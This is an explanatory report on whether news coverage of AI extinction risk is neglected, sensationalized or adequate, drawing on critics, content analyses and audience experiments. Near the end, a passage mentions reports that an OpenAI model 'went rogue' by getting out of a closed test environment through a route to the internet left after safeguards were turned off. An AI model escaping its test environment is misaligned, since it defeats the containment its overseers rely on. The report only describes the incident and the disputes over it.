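# News coverage of AI extinction risk: is it neglected, sensationalized or reported adequately?

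## What critics say about the coverage, and how it grew from 2014 to 2026

News coverage of AI extinction risk is reporting and commentary on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. The usual scenario involves superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, with goals that conflict with human survival. Experts disagree about the size of the risk. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Both can be true, since a researcher may take a 10%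 chance of extinction seriously without thinking it imminent.

Critics of the press disagree just as sharply, partly because they use different measures. Some look at how many items deal with extinction and how that compares with the rest of AI news. Others look at whether reporters accurately describe the claims, the evidence and the disagreement among experts. A third measure is the choice of sources, because an accurate story may still quote only executives or only campaigners. A fourth is the effect on the audience, who may come away informed, frightened or unmoved. An outlet can do well by one measure and badly by another. TIME, for instance, interviewed Tegmark and then had to correct the article. It had reported that 3,000 people signed an open letter on AI, when over 30,000 had, and that they wanted to halt all AI development, when they wanted to pause only work on systems more powerful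 than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

### From Hawking's warning to the summer of 2026

Extinction by machine was an old theme in fiction before it became a news story in 2014. That October, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher. Warnings from well-known people, individually or in long lists, also triggered most of the later peaks in coverage, but these warnings have increasingly come from people closer to the technology.

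*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language of articles from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and found that AI news became more focused on risk after the release. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalled in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that early stories dealt with copyright and students cheating on essays rather than extinction. She dates the shift to extinction to February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

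Four events then came within ten weeks. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. A week later TIME printed an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter far too mild. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium because he believed that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted his reasoning at length. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, released its statement.

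The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* in Popular Science, more than 350 people signed, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed too, and The Wire Science noted that a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice had as well. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the organizers kept the statement short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message.

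That brevity suited news desks. Reporters could quote the whole statement and did not have to explain how AI would kill anyone, because the statement doesn't explain it. The story was therefore about who had signed. The New York Times headline read "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", although academics were prominent on the list. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) judge the statement the most successful attempt so far to win media attention for AI risk. TIME followed with a cover dated 12 June that read "The End of Humanity".

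Many writers have since said that the alarm died down. Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* in May 2024. TechCrunch's review of that year, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, said the industry's cheerful vision of AI had drowned out the warnings. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* that the panic "reached a peak and then fell down". As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, introduced an interview in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* with the remark that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world".

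None of these writers counted articles, and several were not really writing about the press. Axios cited Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI, which left nobody influential at the company to question Altman's push to deploy AI fast. Weiss-Blatt's evidence was mostly legislative. California's governor had vetoed SB-1047, a bill that safety groups supported, and European officials were having second thoughts about the EU's AI Act. TechCrunch described a sales pitch that worked. So safety advocates clearly lost influence over companies and lawmakers in 2024, but these judgements don't establish whether newspapers also printed less about extinction.

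There was certainly no long silence about AI risk. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained in a public post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later, in *Apocalypse Now?*, the Fox News media critic Howard Kurtz (2025) asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI", citing recent pieces from the New York Times and the Washington Post. Public radio also covered a new warning that month, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). Kurtz's "suddenly" suggests that coverage had been quieter before. At most, one can say that coverage probably dipped in 2024, by an unknown amount, and had recovered by the autumn of 2025.

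Resignations renewed the alarm in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with an open letter saying the world was in peril from a whole set of crises, of which AI was only one. Safety advocates had meanwhile begun to reach the public without relying on the press. By April, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, they were training and paying online video creators. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. One sponsored YouTube video brought the British group ControlAI 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its own channel. The much larger wave of coverage in September 2026 began when another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning. According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had already given the same warning at least four times since 2023.

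### The complaint of neglect

Safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who think extinction risk is serious and deserves more public attention, were complaining of neglect even while coverage was building to its 2023 peak. Tegmark's article, published on 25 April 2023, is modelled on the film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists who have found a comet heading for Earth cannot compete with celebrity gossip for attention. He described the most influential responses to superintelligence as "denial, mockery, and resignation", and wrote that most media "hardly mention it at all".

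The complaint is specifically about superintelligence, which Tegmark thinks is missing from the discussion. He grants that people talk about bias, surveillance, job loss and a dozen other harms, and he wants more attention for all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that measures against deepfakes or even AI-enabled bioterrorism do nothing to solve the superintelligence problem. By this standard, a newspaper could run an AI story every day, most of them critical, and still neglect superintelligence.

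Tegmark's claim was soon out of date, though, as a description of the amount of coverage. The Center for AI Safety statement came out five weeks later, and Weiss-Blatt quotes him celebrating soon afterwards that the extinction threat was "going mainstream". Trippenbach and colleagues, who write from the safety side, assume that warnings from authority figures have had prominent coverage since ChatGPT came out, and worry that the public did not respond.

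Later complaints are more about tone. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a contribution to Nieman Lab's predictions for 2025, Shakeel Hashim wrote that most journalists meet talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work) with "an eyeroll and a scoff" because they think it is a marketing stunt. He compared this to how reporters spent decades balancing climate science against its deniers after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that dangerous warming was under way. He wants the media to stop assuming that the talk is only marketing, pay for far more AI reporting, and investigate what such systems would do to policing, war and inequality.

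Hashim knows AI journalism well. He edits the AI newsletter Transformer and is grants director at Tarbell, which funds AI journalism, so he also has a stake in the second remedy. But the eyeroll is his impression, and he gives no figures for it. The climate comparison is also weaker than it looks, because reporters failed on climate by presenting a scientific consensus as an open dispute, whereas extinction risk really is disputed. His more modest point still holds. A journalist can find out whether the people making a forecast are sincere, or what they are doing about it, without believing the forecast.

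The standard example of outright ridicule is a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after Yudkowsky's article came out. Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert was predicting the death of literally everyone on Earth, and asked whether she would agree "that does not sound good". The transcript at The American Presidency Project records laughter at that question and three more times before she moved on with "Thank you for the drama". Shortly afterwards another reporter apologized for returning to "a little more serious topic". The headlines also made light of the question. Mediaite's began *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* and went on to mention the "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse", while the Independent's was *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* the end of everyone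 (Asher, 2023).

The full exchange is less damning. The more serious topic was Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter whom Russia had just arrested. Doocy also pressed his question ("It sounds crazy. But is it?"), and Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had a "comprehensive process" in place. The exchange got worse when Doocy then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, and she replied that the administration was taking this very seriously. Self-awareness is the danger portrayed in films. According to the subtitle of Tegmark's article, published a few weeks later, superintelligence would probably destroy humanity through competence, not because it had turned "evil or conscious". The risk was discussed in front of the national press, but inaccurately.

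Examples of outlets simply leaving out the story are harder to find. Straight Arrow News uses an automated tool to flag stories that one political side has missed. It found 11 outlets carrying an AI pioneer's remark that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change, none of them left-leaning. But the tool follows one news item at a time, so this result shows very little about which outlets cover the risk in general.

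Editors can fairly reply that a reporter can check whether a chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice, but not a forecast about a machine that does not exist yet, and that the experts a reporter would call contradict one another. John Mecklin, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and has spent years covering nuclear war and climate change as threats to civilization, told Columbia Journalism Review that there were "significant differences of opinion" over whether superintelligence will arrive at all, let alone when. These are good reasons to word stories carefully, but not to avoid the subject. Columbia Journalism Review concluded that if experts are seriously debating whether AI is an existential threat, journalists may have to get used to covering it in those terms.

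### The complaint of panic

Accelerationists, the technologists and investors who want faster AI development, regard the same coverage as harmful panic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for this view in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described fear of AI as one of many moral panics over new technology. He argued that a computer program is not alive and wants nothing, so it has no motive to kill anyone, and that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis. He also suspected some of them of self-interest, since an established company may welcome regulation that keeps competitors out.

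Tegmark had already answered the objection about wants by pointing out that a person running from a heat-seeking missile would not be reassured to hear that AI cannot have goals. The objection about testing is harder to answer, and it is much the same as the editors' reply.

While Andreessen was writing about the public mood in general, Weiss-Blatt has criticized journalists in particular. *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023) and the posts around it gave the mass media "a key role in promoting AI Doomers", and she also criticized the coverage in a longer Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Part of her argument is that editors have an incentive to run alarming stories because they attract readers. A Guardian writer reported that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion, and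 a Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was, according to its writer, the site's most-read story on the day it appeared. Her prime example is a headline announcing that humans could go extinct when evil superhuman robots rise up "like the Terminator". Safety advocates would dislike that headline as much as she does, because it gets their argument wrong.

She also argues that news stories quote warnings of catastrophe without telling readers that the people quoted often belong to two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew up around online forums on reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity by calculation. A few very rich donors finance much of this work. She put the total at half a billion dollars in 2023 and $1.6 billion a year later. These sums paid for research as well as advocacy, so they are weak evidence of how stories reach the newspapers. Still, her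 advice to report who is giving a warning and who pays them is sound, and it applies equally to investors who say there is nothing to fear.

She writes "flooded", but her evidence is a selection of striking headlines, which does not establish how many such stories there were. A Wall Street Journal columnist went further, claiming in a piece republished by To Vima that an AI expert who does not stress existential risk is "condemned to invisibility". The columnist's example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Yet when Kurtz criticized the New York Times for its frightening essay, he conceded that it quoted Meta's AI chief on the other side. He complained that readers would remember the frightened expert better, which concerns the audience rather than reporters' choice of sources.

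Weiss-Blatt and Hashim both accuse the press of false balance. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) reviewed a documentary that sets Yudkowsky beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and called this "bothsidesism" because it treats baseless claims as equal to well-supported ones. Hashim made the same criticism of climate reporters, but he fears that repeating their mistake leads editors to give warnings about AI too little weight, while Weiss-Blatt fears it leads them to give the warnings too much. Editors can't settle this with a rule about balance unless they first form some view of how good the evidence is.

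By 2026 more powerful people were making the complaint, aiming it at campaigners more than at reporters. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed heated rhetoric from "doomers". The evidence linking the attack to such rhetoric was a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name with posts about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In September the conservative outlet The Daily Wire accused television interviewers of stoking fear over Coxon's resignation, but insisted in the same article that the government take such concerns seriously.

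Many of the warnings come from people who build the systems, which makes it harder to call the coverage a panic. Altman, whose company employs Lehane, signed the 2023 statement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) argued that the warnings were worth listening to because the technology's own creators admit it could wipe out humanity. A reporter who quotes the head of a leading laboratory on the dangers of his own product is doing ordinary journalism, even if the quotation alarms readers. Andreessen's suspicion about self-interest has some force against executives with competitors to shut out, but less against Hinton, who had left the industry when he began to speak.

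Other critics distrust the alarm because it comes from the AI industry, not because there is too much of it. They say reporters who repeat it are advertising the industry's product. The historian Lee Vinsel named this fault "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims. AI ethics scholars, who give priority to present harms and corporate power, complain that the alarm distracts from them. The linguist Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and bias.

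## Content analyses: how often the press reports extinction risk, and in what terms

Counting news items can partly show whether the press has covered extinction risk heavily or hardly at all. Researchers do this with content analysis, which sorts a sample of news items into categories by fixed rules. They choose outlets, dates and search words, define each category, and have coders apply the definitions to every item. Usually two people code some of the items separately to check that they reach the same answers. In recent studies, a language model then codes the rest, because there are tens of thousands of items. The resulting percentages depend on what the press printed, how the researchers defined the categories, and what total they divided by.

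### How the categories change the answer

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most direct count of extinction coverage. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Paywalls and dead links made nearly three quarters of the eligible articles unavailable, leaving 42,853. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect of AI it found, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand into kinds of harm, and the model sorted the rest.

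Their category "existential risks" covers the collapse of civilization as well as human extinction. An article can fall into more than one category.

| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, elections, deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, crime) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse, hate, violence) | 8.3% |
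| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six in the table, but the researchers started with twelve broad categories and dropped the six that the model most often failed to recognize. If all twelve are kept and summaries are counted instead of articles, existential risk ranks ninth, with 3.5% of the total. The hand-sorted sample used thirty narrower categories of harm, and existential risk ranks eighth there with 38 summaries, one more than discrimination and bias. Discrimination looks far bigger in the table because it shares a row with privacy and crime, while existential risk has its own. Discrimination does lead existential risk by another measure, as the model found discrimination in 13% of the articles. The dataset could therefore be used to support either the view that extinction crowds out present harms or the opposite view.

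The percentages are also shares of bad news only. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers could read. An article that mentions extinction in one sentence counts as much as a cover story about it. The model's errors probably push the figure up slightly. It found 95% of the summaries that the human coders had marked as existential, but a quarter of the summaries it marked that way belonged in other categories. The instructions printed in the paper's appendix define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the entry on ethics. Since the model still found nearly all the existential summaries, it either had a correct definition or relied on the category's name.

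Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for those on the left. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Allaham and colleagues call existential risk a "small but not entirely insignificant part" of AI reporting, which seems fair. The figures are hard to reconcile with claims that the press is full of such coverage, though existential risk did get nearly four times as much attention as AI's effect on the environment.

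The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa for the same months. It sorts the negative effects described in 12,385 articles into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Extinction has no category of its own and falls under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", together with unreliable software, decisions that nobody can explain and the welfare of AI systems. About 20% of the American articles fall into that category, and between 14% and 21% in the other countries. Quoting the 20% as the share on extinction would overstate it roughly threefold, judging by the 6.7% that the earlier study found for North America.

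American outlets on the left and right also report different worries within the category, so similar percentages can describe coverage with opposite concerns. Left-leaning outlets, which included Mashable, Slate and Vox, tended to report that AI doesn't work well enough, for example that users can easily break ChatGPT's safeguards. Right-leaning outlets, which included Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, concentrated on AI that is too capable and might "annihilate" humankind. The researchers illustrate this contrast with examples, not counts, and the right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles.

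### Number and share

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* is the best evidence for the months around ChatGPT's launch. It covers 5,846 articles from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, drawn from 18 of the most visited free news sites, so the New York Times and the Washington Post are missing. Media attention rose tenfold after the launch according to the abstract, but a little over sixfold according to the monthly averages in the results (132 articles before and 842 after).

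The study uses "frame" in the linguist's sense of the situation a word calls to mind, rather than the angle of a story. "Warn", for instance, implies a speaker and a danger. Software labelled the frames in every sentence that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as frequent relative to other frames. Two annotators also read 400 sentences that contained such frames. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it.

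Danger in this study includes fraud, weapons and crime, and the researchers attribute much of the increase to worries about cheating, scams and abuse. The category closest to extinction is very broad or unspecified threats, whose share of the danger sentences roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%. That category would include many extinction warnings, but also passing remarks that AI carries risks. The sample also ends the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so it leaves out nearly all the coverage that followed.

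By these figures, the 18 sites published about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger before the launch and about 377 afterwards. That is a more than sevenfold increase, although the share of articles mentioning danger grew by less than a fifth.

The number of extinction stories and their share of AI coverage can even move in opposite directions. Suppose news outlets publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, of which 40 (4%) deal with extinction, and 10,000 the next year, of which 200 (2%) do. A critic of AI panic can truthfully say that extinction stories have quintupled, and a safety advocate can truthfully say that their share of AI coverage has halved. The number is the better guide to how often a regular reader comes across claims about extinction, while the share better reflects what editors choose to print once they have decided to cover AI.

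Reports of AI going wrong seem to have followed a similar pattern. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news for AI incidents and hazards. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the same data, also reports that the number is rising but describes the share as stable, so any fall is probably slight.

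The monitor is of limited use for extinction risk, however. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor's software groups all the articles about one happening into a single event. A researcher's resignation reported in hundreds of newspapers would count once, so the monitor is poorly suited to measuring the volume of coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention, some are losing it and others fluctuate. Its examples, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, are mostly present harms.

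AI is also a small part of the news. Nguyen and Wischnewski's *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026), a study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, put AI's share of the New York Times's output at 0.9%. If about 3% of AI articles mention existential risk, as the 27-country study suggests, then roughly one news article in four thousand mentions it. This is a rough guess, because the two figures come from different samples, but it makes Tegmark's complaint of neglect look more reasonable than the headlines of 2023 would suggest. Whether that is too few articles depends on how likely one thinks extinction is, which content analysis cannot settle.

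None of these studies includes the wave of coverage in September 2026. The latest articles any of them classified for existential risk are from October 2024, almost a year before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

### Tone and sources

Until recently most researchers thought the press was too kind to AI. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, summarized their work in the essay *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In 2018, he writes, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later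 reviewed 30 published studies and found that most described coverage as largely positive and concerned with economics. Nielsen acknowledges that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

The press also relied on very few experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* summarizes another study by Brennen and colleagues, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the attention that American and British media gave to AI scholars over thirty years. When coverage depends on so few people, one eminent scientist who changes his mind, as Hinton did in 2023, can alter the tone of many stories.

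Two newer studies seem to contradict the older picture. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Few made grandiose promises about AI, more expressed disappointment with it, and over half mentioned its technical shortcomings. But the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT, so they don't show how the press has covered AI since. The coverage wasn't hostile, either. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%, and the Wall Street Journal was by far the most favourable of the three.

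The study's findings on sources do support the older research. Three quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company, while only eight articles quoted an activist. Of the articles in which everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly favourable, compared with 12% of those in which nobody quoted had a stake. The choice of sources may not determine the tone, since a reporter who sets out to write about a successful product will naturally contact the people who made it.

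Vicsek and colleagues found the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence in only "a few articles", and mass unemployment in five. The word "superintelligence" was almost absent, and the articles that used it tended to criticize the idea as unrealistic. Tegmark's complaint was therefore already accurate for these three newspapers a year before he made it.

The other newer study, by João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen, runs from June 2020 to September 2023 and so includes the first wave of extinction stories. It compares the New York Times with De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's announcement, *Less hype, more drama*, the researchers found less promotion than conflict, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over a technology that the newspapers presented as unavoidable. All three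 papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, which was one way existential fears entered the coverage, though the announcement gives no figure for how often. Magalhães still criticizes the coverage, on grounds close to the complaint about criti-hype. He argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more room to people who call for resistance to it.

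*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) also examined the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and found that stories about generative AI most often discussed its effects on society and the economy. The 27-country study found much the same order of priorities.

Older and newer studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Coverage before ChatGPT was mostly practical and mildly favourable, and it relied on industry sources. After the launch, coverage grew much larger in volume and more worried in tone. It may well have kept relying on industry, because the frame study found that articles quoted people more often and made more references to executives and political leaders. But industry sources no longer guarantee a favourable story. By 2023 the heads of leading laboratories were also telling reporters that AI might kill everyone, whereas company quotations usually promoted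 something when Brennen's team counted sources in 2018.

The studies described here classify the sources of AI news in general, so they can't show whether extinction stories leave out sceptics, as some critics say, or safety advocates. A useful test of the complaints about sources would be to count how many extinction stories quote executives, campaigners, sceptics and independent scientists.

### Killer robots and thinking machines

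Complaints about science fiction in AI news are older than ChatGPT. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton once described coverage of AI as "sensationalised crap", and Nielsen says that many technologists complain in private about an obsession with "killer robots". He confirms that some articles on the subject carry a still from one of the Terminator films, but doesn't indicate how common this is.

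Content analyses suggest that news coverage of AI rarely draws on science fiction. A 2022 report on German coverage by Kimon Kieslich and colleagues is titled *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*. Allaham and colleagues see little evidence that the news media have given in to a doomsday story about AI. They say their low figure for existential risk fits earlier research, including a 2018 report by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and others for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

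Readers see more than the text of an article. Allaham and colleagues worked from titles and article text, and the frame study discarded everything that wasn't text, so a careful article would count as careful in either study even if it ran under a picture of a red-eyed metal skeleton. Headlines may also be more dramatic than the stories beneath them. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and found that they swung between great promise and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". The technologists may therefore be right about the pictures and headlines even if they are wrong about the articles.

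Films also portray AI as having a mind and hostile motives, and journalists' wording can do something similar. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 45.5% of the 1,631 articles in their sample that were mainly about language models described the model as an agent, something that acts rather than something people use. Only 8.8% also credited it with thinking or understanding, and none credited it with feelings. The practice varied between outlets but not between regions, and the New York Times did it more than most. Some writers used human terms as an insult, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject contained a negation that denied it agency.

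These results concern chatbots, not the superintelligence of extinction scenarios. They still matter for accuracy, because a story about a machine that wakes up and turns evil misrepresents the safety advocates' argument. Most newspaper articles about language models evidently avoid such language. The frame study also found no surge in human-like descriptions after ChatGPT came out. The number of sentences that described AI as a thinker or speaker rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2% to 2.3%.

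## Surveys and experiments: what the coverage does to its audience

The evidence that news about AI changes what people think is thin, and much of it concerns fears other than extinction. Critics who accuse the press of spreading panic and safety advocates who want more coverage both assume that coverage has this effect.

### News habits and worry

A survey reported in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the charge of scaremongering. In August 2023 the research firm Dynata asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election, and 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned. People who had used ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E or a similar tool were about as likely to be concerned as people who hadn't. But concern was more common among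 those who followed AI news often, and among those who got it from television. The television audience's odds of being concerned were 1.47 times those of everyone else. Because concern was so widespread, the gap was only about five percentage points, or roughly 86% against 81%.

The study doesn't establish that television is worse than newspapers. Print had nearly the same association with concern, though it was not statistically significant. The television category also included radio, since respondents ticked a box marked "TV and radio", according to the *Survey questions appendix* (2025). The link between television and concern was strongest among people aged 65 and over, who differ from younger people in much more than their viewing habits.

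None of this is about extinction, and people can worry about a faked video of a candidate without having thought about superintelligence. A single survey also can't show that the news caused the worry, because worried people may seek out more news about AI. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could explain the link and that they did not measure how negative television coverage was. In their summary, they still name "sensationalized news coverage" as a likely cause, which goes beyond their data.

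A Dutch study comes closer to separating cause from effect because it questioned the same people several times. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) analysed four survey rounds from January to October 2023, with 1,212 people in the first and 750 in the last. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites, and used software to score how favourable each sentence about ChatGPT was. They estimated what each person had seen by combining each outlet's coverage in the four weeks before a round with how often that person usually read the outlet. They could then check whether people's views had changed since the previous round, and whether they had changed more among those who had seen more coverage.

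News taught people that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of people with fairly high exposure would learn of it by the next round, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to change society or whether they expected the change to be good or bad. The coverage didn't grow more negative over the ten months, and opinion became slightly more favourable.

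The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement in the middle of this period, so the survey could have picked up a reaction to it. The analysis of articles was less likely to, because the researchers searched only for articles that mentioned ChatGPT and scored only the sentences that named it. They also note that they found no panic, so they could not test what effect news has during one. They estimated exposure from the reading habits people reported at the start, which are a rough guide to the articles those people read.

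Still, the Dutch result weakens the inference from the American one that AI news makes people worry. If following the news makes people aware of a technology without changing their opinion of it, the link between AI news and worry may exist partly because worried people pay more attention to the news.

### The distraction complaint

The AI ethics scholars' complaint about distraction is also partly a claim about the audience. In 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "the end-of-humanity hype". That June, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written in reply, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

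The complaint returned in September 2026, when several AI executives joined the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, The Intercept's Natasha Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether the executives were sincere. Either way, she wrote, existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

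In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published the same day, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) takes a kinder view of the people giving the warnings, most of whom he thinks are sincere. He wants urgent legislation against fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright infringement and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, who says existential claims can obscure such dangers even if nobody intends it. Ball also thinks the alarm puts the blame in the wrong place. Many reports said an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" when it got out of a closed test environment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that the company had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

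*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested whether reading extinction stories makes people care less about the harm AI does now. The experiments had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

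The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. They raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance.

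One result favours the distraction complaint. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, 4,800 participants rated all the researchers' statements about each kind of risk, rather than one of each kind as in the second. The difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. A large distraction effect on readers therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

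People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms would include the end of civilization. Perhaps many respondents did not take the existential outcomes literally, or perhaps the scale did not let them rate anything as worse than very bad.

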